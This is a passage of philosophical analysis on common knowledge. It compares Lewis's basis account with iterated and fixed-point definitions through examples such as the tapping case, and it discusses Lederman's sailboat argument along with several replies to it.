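One of his examples suggests why the fixed point can't always be its own basis. Bob is watching an account in which Alice has deposited collateral, and he wants to know whether its value will eventually stay high enough forever. No method guarantees that he will settle on the right answer after finitely many changes of mind. But such a method does exist for the question of whether the value will dip too low *at most twice* and then stay high enough. If it will, this stronger proposition gives Bob a true reason to believe the weaker one. So he can come to know the weaker proposition, but only through another proposition. In Vanderschraaf's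 translation, by contrast, any event that people know can serve as a basis for their reasoning.

The translation also leaves out reasons that fall short of knowledge. The mistaken platform announcement is a basis on Lewis's definition, but no event can represent it in the translation, because condition 3 would then mean that the passengers know something false. We could read K_i as "i has reason to believe", since the argument from basis to fixed point doesn't require what people have reason to believe to be true. But its last step requires that people can combine their reasons, which is doubtful if reasons can conflict.

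Probabilities cause a similar difficulty with conjunction. Someone who gives each of two propositions a probability of at least 0.9 may give their conjunction only 0.8. We can avoid this by stopping at step 3 of that argument and requiring an event such that, whenever it occurs, everyone believes it to the required degree and also believes F to that degree, but need not believe their conjunction to that degree. *Being realistic about common knowledge* (Paternotte 2011) shows that a definition based on Lewis's is formally equivalent to a probabilistic form of common belief. So the connection between Lewis and fixed points doesn't depend on replacing reasons with knowledge, even though Vanderschraaf's translation does so.

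Cubitt and Sugden's argument about explanation is stronger. An information cell contains the possibilities still open to a person after she has drawn all her conclusions, and each state in Aumann's model already specifies everyone's cell. The model does not represent the reasoning behind those conclusions. In *Common Reasoning in Games*, Cubitt and Sugden (2014) start from Lewis instead and model players' steps of reasoning. They argue that this lets them represent common knowledge of any consistent standard of rational choice and avoids certain paradoxes in Aumann's later work on games.

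"Irreconcilable" still seems too strong, because Lewis's account does contain a loop of the kind Harman and Barwise describe. By condition 2, A indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that A holds. This loop allows one state of affairs to support reasons of every order. But it runs through A, whereas the loop in the fixed-point equation runs through common knowledge itself. We can describe Clare and Hugo's conversation without using the concept of common knowledge, and then check whether it meets the conditions. So Lewis's definition isn't circular, although the condition it places on a basis is. The fixed-point equation specifies the states we are looking for, and a basis such as their conversation is evidence that we are in one of them.

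## When every finite level holds and the fixed point fails

If a fact is common knowledge by the fixed-point definition, every finite level of mutual knowledge of it holds. The converse may fail, because all the finite levels might hold for a fact F in a state outside the greatest fixed point G. Whether such states exist depends on how people can combine what they know.

### Why the definitions usually agree

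Suppose knowledge is closed under infinite conjunction, so that whoever knows each of infinitely many facts also knows that they all hold. Then C(F), the event that every finite level holds, is the same event as G.

1. At any state in C(F), everyone knows F, because level 1 holds there. Everyone also knows that level 1 holds, because level 2 does, and in general knows that level n holds because level n + 1 does.
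2. By closure, everyone knows that F and all the levels hold together. So C(F) ⊆ M(F ∩ C(F)), which makes C(F) self-supporting and places it inside G.
3. G guarantees every level, so it lies inside C(F).

The proof doesn't require that what people know is true, so it also works for belief. But step 2 uses closure at *every* state in C(F), not just the actual one. If Ann can combine infinitely many facts but can't rule out a state in which all the levels hold and Bob can't combine them, the argument fails, even if Bob can in fact combine them.

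Information cells guarantee closure, and so do *Kripke models*, which are more general. In a Kripke model, each person has a set of states she considers possible at each state, but these sets may overlap and may leave out the actual state. She believes an event when it contains all the states she considers possible, so closure holds for the same reason as with cells. Van Benthem and Sarenac observe in *The Geometry of Knowledge* that this is why the two definitions coincide in the standard models of epistemic logic. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) proves a similar result for people who come to know things at different times. It uses Kleene's fixed-point theorem, which says that the greatest fixed point of a function like the one that takes X to M(F ∩ X) is the intersection of the events produced by applying the function repeatedly, starting with the event that contains every state. The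 theorem requires the function to preserve the intersections of shrinking sequences of events, which is another form of closure under infinite conjunction.

Certainty, understood as probability 1, also passes the test. If someone gives each proposition on an infinite list probability 1, the probability that at least one is false is at most 0 + 0 + 0 + ..., which is 0, so she gives their conjunction probability 1 too. If belief requires only some lower probability, she may believe each of two propositions without believing their conjunction, and Lederman notes that the corresponding definitions are then not equivalent.

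For knowledge, the two definitions agree in any model with finitely many states, whether or not closure holds. The levels in such a model eventually stop changing, so for some n, level n is the same event as level n + 1. Everyone then knows level n whenever it occurs, which makes it a self-evident event that implies F. So F is common knowledge by the fixed-point definition wherever level n holds. A gap therefore requires infinitely many states and someone who knows each of infinitely many things without knowing them all together.

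### Taps that never stop

Adding one more state to the example of Ann and Bob's numbers produces a gap. Suppose somebody taps out the numbers instead of whispering them. Ann and Bob sit in separate rooms, and each hears one tap a second, then a bell after the last tap. As before, Ann's number is odd, Bob's is even, the two are consecutive, and the state is the smaller number. In the new state, ∞, the tapping never stops in either room. Both know that the tapping stops in both rooms or in neither.

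In state 5, Ann hears five taps and a bell, which leaves her with the possibilities {4, 5}, just as the whisper did. In state ∞ she never hears a bell. After five taps she has ruled out every state below 4, which leaves {4, 5, 6, ..., ∞}, and after seven taps she is left with {6, 7, 8, ..., ∞}. Bob's evidence grows in the same way, and after six taps he is left with {5, 6, 7, ..., ∞}. Each of them eventually rules out any given finite state, but after any number of taps, neither can rule out that the tapping will stop later.

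Here, a person knows an event at a state if she will eventually have evidence there that guarantees it, so she knows whatever she is in a position to find out by listening. Each body of evidence she could have is compatible with some set of states, and these sets generate a *topology*, a collection of "open" sets closed under finite intersections and arbitrary unions. K_i(E) is then the *interior* of E, the largest open set inside it. Van Benthem and Sarenac read open sets as pieces of evidence in this way, following an older tradition in intuitionistic logic.

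Knowledge of this kind is monotone, and anything known is true. Anyone who knows something can find out that she knows it. Knowledge is also closed under finite conjunction, because if one number of taps is enough to establish E and another is enough to establish E′, the larger number is enough to establish both. But it isn't closed under infinite conjunction. In state ∞, Ann can establish "the state is at least k" for every finite k, but she can't establish that the tapping never stops, which follows from all of these together.

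Let F again be the event that the state is not 0, or in other words that Bob's number is not 0. At the finite states nothing has changed, so level n holds from state n + 1 up. At ∞, every level holds:

- After three taps Ann is left with {2, 3, 4, ..., ∞}, and after two taps Bob is left with {1, 2, 3, ..., ∞}. Both therefore know F, so level 1 holds at ∞, and level 1 is the event {2, 3, 4, ..., ∞}.
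- If level n is the event {n + 1, n + 2, ..., ∞}, then at ∞ both eventually hear enough taps to rule out every state below n + 1. Both therefore know that level n holds, so level n + 1 holds at ∞ too.

Level k fails at each finite state k, so all the levels hold only at ∞, and C(F) = {∞}. By the iterated definition, it is common knowledge at ∞ that Bob's number is not 0.

Neither of them knows that all the levels hold. To know this, Ann would need evidence that ruled out every possibility except ∞, and she never has such evidence. So M(C(F)) is empty.

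Every finite level holds in each state of a solution to the fixed-point equation X = M(F ∩ X), so a solution must be either {∞} or the empty event. If X is {∞}, then M(F ∩ X) is M({∞}), which is empty, so {∞} is not a solution. The greatest fixed point is therefore empty, and by the fixed-point definition F is not common knowledge in any state.

Van Benthem and Sarenac prove that fixed-point common knowledge always comes from the open sets that the two people's topologies share. Apart from the empty event and the event containing every state, the only shared open set here is "the tapping will stop". It is self-evident because both people hear a bell whenever it is true. So if the tapping stops, it is common knowledge that it stops. If it never stops, this isn't common knowledge by either definition.

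### No basis, if reasons have to be proofs

No basis for F exists at ∞ either, at least if we state Lewis's conditions in terms of knowledge, as Vanderschraaf does. If A were a basis, M(A) would be a self-supporting event that occurred at ∞, and there is no such event.

Each of the following candidates fails one of the conditions. Let A be the event that the state is at least 10. At ∞ both can establish A, so condition 1 holds. Condition 2 requires that whenever Ann knows A, she knows that Bob knows it too. But in state 10 Ann hears eleven taps and a bell, so she knows A. Bob hears ten taps and a bell and can't rule out state 9, so he doesn't know A. Every event of the form "the state is at least k", with k above 0, fails in the same way at its lowest state. The event "the tapping never stops" avoids this problem because it includes no finite states, but it fails condition 1 because neither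 Ann nor Bob can know it.

Lewis's own definition is more generous because it allows inductive reasons. After a million taps, many people would think they had good reason to believe that the tapping will never stop. Namachivayam gives an exact standard for such reasons, based on how often a person is willing to change her mind while investigating a question. Someone willing to change her mind once can believe from the start that the tapping will never stop, and give up this belief if she hears the bell. If the tapping never stops, she is right and never has to change her mind. If Ann and Bob both accept this standard, "the tapping never stops" meets all of Lewis's conditions at ∞: it holds, both have inductive reason to believe it, and it indicates to both that they have such reason and that Bob's number is not 0.

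So there is a basis at ∞ if reasons can be inductive, but not if they must be proofs. Namachivayam allows for a gap even when reasons are inductive, because people may have a true reason for each order but no principled way to combine them into one reason for the whole series.

### Not knowing that one doesn't know

The tapping example relies on a failure of negative introspection. In state ∞ Ann never finds out that the tapping will stop, and she never finds out that she never will, since for all she can tell the bell is about to ring. Some failure of this kind is unavoidable. If Ann's knowledge is true, monotone and negatively introspective, and every set of states counts as an event, then her knowledge is closed under infinite conjunction. To prove this, take any events E₁, E₂, E₃, ..., and let D be the event that she fails to know at least one of them.

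1. Whenever D occurs, there is some Eₙ that she doesn't know. By negative introspection she knows that she doesn't know it, so she knows D.
2. Whenever D doesn't occur, she doesn't know D, because she knows only truths. By negative introspection she knows that she doesn't know D. By step 1, not knowing D implies that D doesn't occur, so she knows that D doesn't occur.
3. If D doesn't occur, she knows every Eₙ, so they are all true. By step 2 and monotonicity, she knows that they are all true.

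The example does without negative introspection, but this is a minor objection because negative introspection is the most doubtful of the standard assumptions about knowledge. Economists, however, normally work with information partitions, which build it in, so they won't find the gap in their models.

### Levels beyond the finite ones

One could try to repair the iterated definition by adding more levels. Call C(F) *level ω*, after the first infinite ordinal. (Ordinals number the positions in a series that may continue after infinitely many steps.) Level ω + 1 is then the event that everyone knows that level ω holds, level ω + 2 is the event that everyone knows this, and so on. After any endless run of levels, the next level is the event that they all hold. For knowledge, the levels can only shrink, so they must eventually stop changing, and they stop at the greatest fixed point. In the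 tapping example, level ω is {∞} and level ω + 1 is empty, so the levels stop changing at ω + 1.

In other models, reaching the fixed point takes longer. Lismont and Mongin study *neighbourhood models*, which list the propositions each person believes at each state. They require only that someone who believes a proposition also believes whatever it entails. One of their models has the states 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by ω and ω + 1. At each state, everyone believes exactly those propositions that are true at some earlier state.

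A proposition that is true in every state has 0 as its earliest state, so everyone believes it from state 1 on. From state 2 on, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. All the finite levels therefore hold together only at ω and ω + 1. The claim that they all hold has ω as its earliest state, so everyone believes this claim only at ω + 1. No state comes after ω + 1, so nobody in any state believes that everyone believes the claim. At ω + 1, then, every finite level of belief holds and everyone believes that they all hold, but the proposition still isn't common belief by the fixed-point definition.

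Lismont and Mongin can make the process stop at any ordinal by choosing a longer or shorter line of states. At state 2, the people in these models believe two contradictory propositions, one true only in state 0 and the other only in state 1. The models are good evidence about what monotonicity alone allows, but they don't show that anyone could reasonably be in such a condition. Ann and Bob make a better case for taking the gap seriously, because their knowledge is true and closed under finite conjunction.

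Infinitary logics, which allow infinitely long conjunctions, give a similar result. In one that treats belief as Kripke models do, common belief is provably equivalent to the conjunction of all the finite levels. In one that assumes only monotonicity, common belief implies every level, including the transfinite ones, but no level implies common belief. So replacing "every finite level" with "every level up to some large ordinal" would not guarantee common belief any more than stopping at level 4 would, even though some level is enough in any particular model.

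### Squares, robots and limits

Barwise denied that the iterated and fixed-point approaches are equivalent, contrary to what he called accepted wisdom. He thought the assumptions that would make them equivalent are false for knowledge, but "not so implausible" for merely having information, at least in finite situations. Perhaps the two cases differ because someone can have information that she hasn't put together. If her situation carries the information that each level holds, it arguably carries the information that they all do, but knowing that they all do takes a further step.

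On this explanation, the gap comes from people's limited ability to draw conclusions. In the tapping example, the gap arises without any such limit. Even if Ann reasoned and remembered perfectly, she couldn't establish that the tapping never stops, because her evidence never implies it.

Van Benthem and Sarenac set out to recover Barwise's distinction within ordinary epistemic logic. They suspected that the two definitions coincide in the standard models because those models are too coarse. In their counterexample, the states are the points of a plane that have rational coordinates. One person's evidence at a point is a horizontal interval around it, so she knows the height exactly and the horizontal position only approximately. The other person's evidence is a vertical interval.

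Along the horizontal axis they place ever smaller squares that approach the origin from the right. In the nth square, level n holds everywhere on the axis, but at some point there the second person doesn't know that it holds. Outside the squares, the fact in question is true everywhere. At the origin, the first person can establish any given level by choosing an interval short enough to avoid the early squares. But every interval, however short, contains some of the later squares, and so contains points where some level fails. So every level holds at the origin, but she doesn't know that they all do. The squares play the same role as the finite states in the tapping example.

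The authors concede that their construction is "logicky" and would prefer an example with independently motivated points. They also leave open whether the rational plane has any deeper meaning as a model of information. They prove that the usual axioms for fixed-point common knowledge are complete for these models as well as for the standard ones. The same finite sentences about knowledge and fixed-point common knowledge are therefore valid in both, and the difference appears only when one considers infinitely many levels together. *Common Knowledge Always, Forever* (2026) defines common knowledge by a fixed point in a broader family of topological models. It notes that this amounts to reachability in relational models but may be more complex in topological ones.

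In a case from computer science, the difficulty is timing rather than knowledge. *Timely Common Knowledge* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2013) describes an automated car wash in which two robots wash the left and right sides of a car and a third dries it. Each robot has to start within certain times of the others, so it should start only if it knows that the others will start in time, which requires them to know the same about it. The paper defines the knowledge the robots need as a greatest fixed point, with a separate event for each robot.

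The robots' knowledge is closed under infinite conjunction because the model gives them information cells. If all the requirements have deadlines, as they do at the car wash, and the robots remember their past states, an infinite list of finite conditions is equivalent to the fixed point for any fact that stays true once it becomes true. But if a robot only has to act at *some* time, with no deadline, each of infinitely many conditions may hold at some time without there being a time at which they all hold, just as for every number n there is a time more than n minutes from now but no time later than all of these. The function that defines the fixed point then no longer preserves the intersections of shrinking sequences of sets. Without further assumptions, one has to continue the iteration past the finite levels, which Gonczarowski and Moses offer as an example "of sorts" of what Barwise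 had in mind.

The same thing happens to Ann. For each level, she eventually hears enough taps to establish it, but she never hears enough to establish them all.

Bach and Cabessa (2011), in *Common knowledge and limit knowledge*, present a similar-looking result about a different question, namely what *limit* the levels of mutual knowledge approach. Their states are the natural numbers, and Alice and Bob have ordinary information cells. Alice's are {0}, {1, 3}, {2, 4}, {5, 7}, {6, 8} and so on, and Bob's are {0, 2}, {1}, {3, 5}, {4, 6} and so on. Let E be the event that the state isn't 0. Each further level of mutual knowledge of E excludes one more even number, so E is iterated common knowledge exactly at the odd numbers. Yet Bach and Cabessa show that, with a suitable topology on the set of events, the levels approach the event that the state is even.

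With information cells, iteration and the fixed point agree, and both give the odd numbers here. The limit differs because the paper uses an unusual measure of how close two events are, which in effect swaps the labels of the even and odd numbers. On the more natural measure, by which events are close if they agree about a long initial run of states, the limit is just the intersection. The paper also shows that, for suitable models and topologies, limit knowledge that the players of a game are rational can support any solution concept. This makes limit knowledge a flexible tool, but it also suggests that the results depend mostly on the choice of topology.

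### Infinitely many separate messages

A single event, such as an announcement, usually establishes all the levels at once. *Access-based Intuitionistic Knowledge* (2020) observes that in such cases it may seem evident that people who have common knowledge know that they have it. It adds that one can construct examples in which people reach common knowledge only through infinitely many steps of communication. If common knowledge is just the conjunction of all the levels, it doesn't follow in these cases that anyone knows the conjunction.

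Lederman calls a case of this kind "supertask secrets". (A *supertask* consists of infinitely many tasks completed in a finite time.) The professor from Maine programs a computer to send messages to her students, and both the computer and the students can perform supertasks. Each student first reads that the professor is from Maine. More lines then appear, with the interval between them halving each time, so infinitely many appear within a few seconds. The nth line tells the student that the others know that mutual knowledge at level n holds, but don't know that she knows this. Lederman finds the case hard to think about, but he suggests some readers will say that the students end up with mutual knowledge at every level, yet it still isn't public among them that the professor is from Maine.

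His description doesn't settle whether the students can combine the lines. If they can't, each student can consult any line but can't use the whole series as a single piece of evidence, which puts them in Ann's position at ∞. Every finite level then holds but the fixed point may fail, so someone who feels that Maine isn't public has a reason to prefer the fixed-point definition to the iterated one.

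Now suppose the super-students can combine the lines, and can do so in every other state in which all the levels hold, so that none of them has to allow for classmates who can't. By the equivalence proof, the fixed point then holds as well. Anyone who still thinks that the super-students lack public information must therefore reject the fixed-point definition too. The gap would also disappear for Ann and Bob if the taps came at ever shorter intervals and each of them could treat an infinite series of taps without a bell as one piece of evidence. This evidence would leave open only ∞, so the event {∞} would become self-evident.

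The apparent secrecy may also be misleading. Each line includes a denial that the others know something about what the student knows, but a later line soon overturns it. None of these denials stands once all the lines have appeared, but a reader who imagines the first three or four lines will mostly remember the denials.

The gap may be partly an artefact of the models, since nobody listens to taps for ever. At any moment Ann has heard only finitely many taps. If we count only what those taps already guarantee, some finite level fails, and the two definitions agree that F isn't common knowledge. More generally, any finite number of observations combine into one strongest piece of evidence. If people knew exactly what their strongest piece of evidence guaranteed, their knowledge would be closed under infinite conjunction and there would be no gap.

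Defenders of the iterated definition can't easily dismiss the example by saying that Ann only *could* come to know each level. They rely on the same idea when they credit the Oxford dons with beliefs about their grandmothers that the dons have never considered but could infer. If being able to reach each level is enough for having it, then Ann and Bob have every level at ∞.

Unlike someone with infinitely many beliefs about Santa Claus, Ann has no general belief from which the whole series follows. The gap is therefore a real difference between having evidence for each level and having evidence for all of them together. People are unlikely to encounter it at dinner, where a single quarrel at the next table supports every level at once.

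## When Lewis's conditions hold and iterated knowledge fails

The two-state model of the quarrel assumes that both diners can tell perfectly whether there is a quarrel. Lederman argues in *Uncommon Knowledge* that perception is never that exact. He thinks that even when two people look together at something large and obvious, slight differences in how it looks to them make some level of mutual knowledge fail. If he is right, a fact can be public without being iterated common knowledge. Lewis's conditions may still hold in such a case, because they require reasons to believe rather than knowledge.

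### The sailboat

Roman and Columba are ideal reasoners and contestants on a game show. Each has a button, and both can clearly see each other's faces and the middle of the stage. The hosts first bring out a toy sailboat with a 100 cm mast, the "test". They then replace it with a boat picked at random from a collection of various sizes. If the new mast is taller than the test and both contestants press their buttons, each wins $1,000. A contestant who presses alone, or presses when the new mast isn't taller, pays $100. Today the new mast is 300 cm tall.

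Few people would deny that it is public between Roman and Columba that the mast is taller than 100 cm. Lederman argues against the widespread view that whatever is public among ideal reasoners is iterated common knowledge among them, provided it is also public that they are ideal reasoners. The hosts have announced that Roman and Columba are ideal reasoners, so on this view they should have every level of mutual knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

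A mast that looks 300 cm tall to Roman may look a little shorter to Columba, since their visual systems make small errors independently. By the principle of *interpersonal ignorance*, if the mast looks a certain height to one of them, then for all that person knows, it looks slightly shorter to the other. ("For all Roman knows, p" means that Roman doesn't know that p is false.) Suppose that "slightly shorter" means 10 cm shorter, that the hosts have publicly taught both contestants this, and that the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman. The argument then runs as follows.

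1. For all Roman knows, it looks 290 cm tall to Columba.
2. Roman knows that if it looks 290 cm tall to her, then for all she knows, it looks 280 cm tall to him. So for all Roman knows, for all Columba knows, it looks 280 cm tall to Roman.
3. Roman knows that Columba knows that the principle applies to him too. So he can't rule out that she can't rule out that, for all he knows, it looks 270 cm tall to her.

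Each step takes off 10 cm and adds a level. After 20 steps, the mast looks 100 cm tall to one of the contestants. The last step needs the further principle that if the mast looks a certain height to someone, then for all she knows, it is that height. This gives a mast of exactly 100 cm, which isn't taller than the test. So mutual knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm fails at level 21, if not before, and the contestants don't have iterated common knowledge of it. They also lack fixed-point common knowledge, which would guarantee every level of mutual knowledge.

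Lederman uses a margin of 3% rather than 10 cm. He supposes that when two masts differ in height by 3%, people correctly judge which is taller 80% of the time, as related experiments roughly suggest. Being right 80% of the time isn't enough for knowledge, just as nobody knows that a coin with an 80% bias towards heads will land heads. Thirty-seven steps of 3% bring 300 cm down to about 97 cm. A smaller margin would only make the chain longer.

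Ann and Bob's consecutive numbers produced the same kind of chain, but a rule made those numbers differ, whereas here the chain comes from ordinary eyesight. Readers who distrust talk about how tall a mast "looks" can instead imagine the contestants writing down estimates in centimetres. A contestant who writes 300 can't rule out that the other has written 299, and this is enough to start a chain.

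The argument doesn't require anybody to be unsure about their own mind. Lederman proves this with a model in which each state consists of three numbers: the height of the mast, how tall it looks to Roman and how tall it looks to Columba. Each contestant knows exactly how tall the mast looks to them, knows the other two numbers only within a range, and knows that they know whatever they know. Some philosophers answer similar arguments by saying that knowing something is the same state as knowing that one knows it, but this reply doesn't extend to two people. Roman's knowing how tall the mast is can't be the same state as Columba's knowing that Roman knows it, since Columba might never have heard of Roman.

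### Why belief doesn't help

The argument also applies to belief, because no step relies on the principle that whatever is known is true. Lederman replaces "know" with "justifiably believe" throughout and finds the premises at least as plausible. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, he isn't justified in believing that it doesn't look slightly shorter to Columba. The same chain of reasoning then shows that the contestants lack common justified belief that the mast is taller than 100 cm. If ideal reasoners believe only what they are justified in believing, the contestants lack common belief too.

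One could object that people are often overconfident, so perhaps Roman and Columba each believe, without justification, that the mast looks exactly the same to the other. In his doctoral dissertation, Lederman gives two answers. First, pressing the buttons seems perfectly rational, so we shouldn't explain it by a mistake that both contestants happen to make. Second, we judge that the mast's height is public without first asking whether the contestants form beliefs cautiously or rashly. The second answer seems stronger, because a cautious pair looking at the same mast would share the same public information.

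### From one mast to everything

The sailboat case shows, at most, that one public fact about height isn't common knowledge. Lederman also defends the much stronger hypothesis that people never have common knowledge or common belief of anything.

He starts by varying width, curvature and colour as well as height. For all Roman knows, the boat looks slightly wider and more distorted to Columba than it does to him, and for all he knows, she can't rule out that it looks even more distorted to him. Enough of these steps lead to a possibility in which it looks like a giant piece of canvas hanging from a pole. So it isn't common knowledge that there is a sailboat on the stage. A similar argument that varies pitch and volume suggests that after a public announcement, it isn't common knowledge that anyone spoke words rather than made animal noises.

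The last version is about Roman himself. For all he knows, he looks to Columba exactly as he is. For all she knows, he is slightly greyer, squatter and lumpier than he looks to her. If we alternate between these two principles, we eventually reach a state in which he looks to her like a rock and, for all she knows, is one. Since rocks don't know anything, at some level the two of them don't mutually know that Roman knows anything, and at the next level they don't mutually know anything at all.

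This stronger claim has less support. Columba has heard Roman speak and remembers meeting him, so she has much more to go on than his shape. Lederman replies that even all of someone's evidence together leaves some slight variation open, and that this variation could be public among ideal reasoners. That is plausible near the start of the chain, but no measurements support it for someone who looks halfway between a man and a rock. He acknowledges that these arguments don't show that people never have common knowledge, since the arguments rely on demanding assumptions about what is public.

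The dissertation adds an argument that doesn't involve measurement. Three people are in a small room, and someone announces that one of them has mud on their forehead. In a series of such cases, one listener's eyelids are slightly more closed each time, by too little for the others to notice, until he seems to be asleep. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that a person knows something only if it would still be true after a change too small for them to notice. If he is right, and every level holds in one case, then everyone knows that each level holds, so each level also holds in the next case. Every level would then still hold when the listener seems to be asleep, which is absurd, so they didn't all hold at the start. Some philosophers reject Williamson's principle for knowledge of one's own mental states, but Lederman thinks they have no similar reason to reject it here, where each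 person needs to know whether somebody else is awake.

### Defending common knowledge

A defender of the iterated definition could deny that the height of the mast is public, just as one could say that it only *seems* open between Ann and Bob that neither heard 0. The denial is harder to accept here, because a mast three times the height of the test, in full view of two people who can see each other looking, is about as clear an example of visual publicity as anyone could construct. Someone who denies that its height is public would have to say the same of most of the examples that introduced the notion.

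It is also hard to deny that the contestants know enough about the margin. The hosts taught it to them in public, so the view under attack implies that it is common knowledge. But with a 10 cm margin, 20 levels of mutual knowledge of the two principles are enough for the argument. The argument doesn't refute theories on which publicity requires only four or five levels, because the chain doesn't rule those levels out.

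The chain would stop only if there were some height, say 200 cm, such that whenever the mast looks taller than that to one contestant, they know that it looks taller than that to the other. A mast that looked 200.001 cm tall to Roman could then never look 199.999 cm tall to Columba. Lederman considers the reply that the chain does stop in his dissertation, using an earlier version of the example in which two contestants judge whether a tree is taller than 6 inches. The tree is 5 feet 10 inches tall. If the chain stopped at 7 inches, the contestants could have common knowledge that the tree was taller than 6. But the hosts could have asked about 8 inches instead. It would still be obvious that the tree was taller, but a chain that stopped at 7 inches would not give the contestants common knowledge of this.

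Daniel Immerman instead rejects interpersonal ignorance as a general principle. As Sbardolini reports his reply, people sometimes know that things appear a certain way and couldn't appear otherwise. If Roman knows that conditions are normal, and that in normal conditions the mast looks the same to both of them, the chain never starts. But to know this, he must know that the small independent errors in their eyesight happen to agree today. Lederman calls this an "absurd level of interpersonal knowledge of phenomenology". Immerman's reply is more plausible for coarse appearances, such as looking much taller than the test, because two people's impressions of those may well agree. But coarse appearances have borderline cases, and a chain that crosses the border raises the same problem.

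Sbardolini accepts Lederman's conclusion for ordinary people but rejects interpersonal ignorance for ideally rational ones. He thinks that when something appears a certain way to an ideally rational person, she knows that it doesn't appear slightly differently to another. He prefers this to Immerman's reply because he also wants to answer an argument from Aumann's theorem. He supposes that ideally rational people with the same starting probabilities could publicly disagree about something, but Aumann proved that their disagreement couldn't be common knowledge. Sbardolini concludes that such people neither disagree nor lack knowledge of one another's minds, which makes them different in kind from us.

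This defence seems to save common knowledge by changing who has it. Sbardolini's ideally rational people have consistent preferences, believe what intuitively follows from their beliefs and update their probabilities by Bayes's rule. Roman could meet all these conditions and still not know how a mast looks to Columba. Lederman's contestants are ideal only in their reasoning, so their eyesight can be imperfect. His formal argument doesn't even require them to know every logical truth.

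Others defend common knowledge because so many theories rely on it. *Common knowledge and its limits* (Nagel 2024) quotes Daniel Greco's warning that if common knowledge is unattainable, we must give up explanations of economic and linguistic behaviour that appeal to it. Lederman replies that theorists use it because it simplifies their models and the statements of their theorems, which is no evidence that people have it. Nagel keeps the phrase "common knowledge" for what is out in the open, but drops the iterated definition. On her account, people have common knowledge when processes such as eye contact unite them in a shared state of knowing. The chain doesn't apply to this shared state, because the state isn't built out of each person's knowledge about the others.

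### What Roman has reason to believe

Bozdag and Roy accept that Roman and Columba lack iterated common knowledge. They argue that the height is public because it meets Lewis's conditions, in Cubitt and Sugden's four-condition version. Let A be the state of affairs on the stage, with the boat in full view of two people who can see each other's faces. Bozdag and Roy assume that A is a basis, so that it indicates to each contestant that the mast is taller than 100 cm and that the other has reason to believe that A holds. They also assume that the contestants share standards of reasoning. By Lewis's theorem, Roman and Columba then have reasons of every order to believe that the mast is taller than 100 cm. Bozdag and Roy also want the margin of error to be public, since Lederman's contestants learned it in public, so they suppose that A also indicates to both contestants that, whatever height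 the mast is, each has reason to believe that the mast is within 10 cm of that height.

This seems to restore the chain of reasoning. Roman has reason to believe that if the mast is 290 cm tall, Columba has reason to believe that it is between 280 and 300 cm. He also has reason to believe that she has reason to believe that if it is 280 cm tall, he has reason to believe that it is between 270 and 290 cm. At some high order, they have reason to believe that if the mast is 100 cm tall, Columba has reason to believe only that it is between 90 and 110 cm. That would conflict with her having good reason to believe that it is taller than 100 cm.

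But all these reasons are conditional. To get from "if the mast is 290 cm tall, Columba has reason to believe that it is between 280 and 300 cm" to the claim about Columba, Roman would need reason to believe that the mast is 290 cm tall. He can't rule that out, but he has no reason to believe it. Someone with one ticket in a large lottery is in a similar position. She has reason to believe that she will lose, although she can't rule out winning, and she has reason to believe that if she wins, she will be rich. It doesn't follow that she has reason to believe she will be rich.

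The same distinction applies at every later step. Lederman's chain consists of possibilities that people can't rule out, and Bozdag and Roy argue that such a chain can continue past 100 cm without giving anyone reason to believe that the mast is short. So the failure of iterated *knowledge* doesn't by itself show that common *reason to believe* fails. This seems right, and it is the most important part of their answer.

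### A model made of butterflies

To show that these claims are consistent, Bozdag and Roy build a model that represents both what each person can rule out and which possibilities each has reason to consider more plausible. In its central state, the mast is 300 cm tall. With a 10 cm margin, Roman can't rule out states in which it is 290 or 310 cm tall, but he has reason to consider 300 more plausible than either. The same is true of Columba. In each of these outer states, the other person can't rule out two further states, in which the mast is 10 cm taller or shorter, and the pattern continues outwards. The resulting diagram has two wings, so they call it a "butterfly".

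Someone knows a proposition if it is true in every state they can't rule out. They have reason to believe it if it is true in the most plausible of those states. For conditional reasons, the model has a separate butterfly centred on each height. To find what Columba has reason to believe given that the mast is 290 cm tall, one looks at the centre of the butterfly for 290. Bozdag and Roy then derive five facts about the central state, where the mast is 300 cm tall.

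1. Both contestants know that the mast is 290, 300 or 310 cm tall.
2. Both have reason to believe that it is 300 cm tall.
3. Both have reasons of every order to believe that it is 290, 300 or 310 cm tall, and therefore that it is taller than 100 cm.
4. Given any other height, they would have reasons of every order to believe that each has reason to believe that the mast is that height.
5. They don't have iterated common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

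The fifth fact follows from reachability. Each step can lower the mast by 10 cm, so a chain of 20 steps reaches a state in which the mast is 100 cm tall. The chain is one step shorter than in Lederman's argument, because the model has a single number for the mast's height and doesn't separately represent how tall it looks to each person.

A single model is enough to prove that reasons of every order are compatible with a failure of iterated knowledge. Bozdag and Roy intend the centre of the butterfly and the four states next to it to model A, but they acknowledge in a note that the model doesn't explicitly represent A as meeting the four conditions. They derive the reasons directly from the plausibility ordering, and they say they don't offer the model as a good general account of reasons or of Lewisian common knowledge. The model therefore supports the claim that the two are compatible,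 but it doesn't establish whether both occur on Lederman's stage.

The model also makes the reasons easy to obtain. At the centre, the most plausible state for both contestants is the actual one. They therefore have reason to believe everything that is true there, including that the mast is *exactly* 300 cm tall, and reasons of every order follow automatically. If such reasons make something public, the exact height is public, although no one watching the show would say so.

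The reasons are harder to make sense of in states away from the centre. The model's rules imply that if the mast were 290 cm tall, both contestants would have reason to believe that it was. But Roman can't tell that state from the actual one, so he doesn't know which height he has reason to believe the mast is. This is strange if his reasons come from how the mast looks to him.

### When the contestants see different heights

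Lederman's three-number states make it possible to repair some of this. Suppose that the mast is 300 cm tall but looks 305 cm tall to Roman and 296 cm tall to Columba, and that each has reason to believe that it is exactly as tall as it looks to them and that it looks the same to the other. Roman then has reason to believe that they both have reasons of every order to believe that the mast is 305 cm tall, and Columba has reason to believe the same about 296 cm. They have no common reason to believe that the mast is any particular height. But both heights are well over 100 cm, so they still have reasons of every order to believe that the mast is taller than the test. Bozdag and Roy's answer therefore still holds when the mast looks different to each of them, but its exact height is no longer public.

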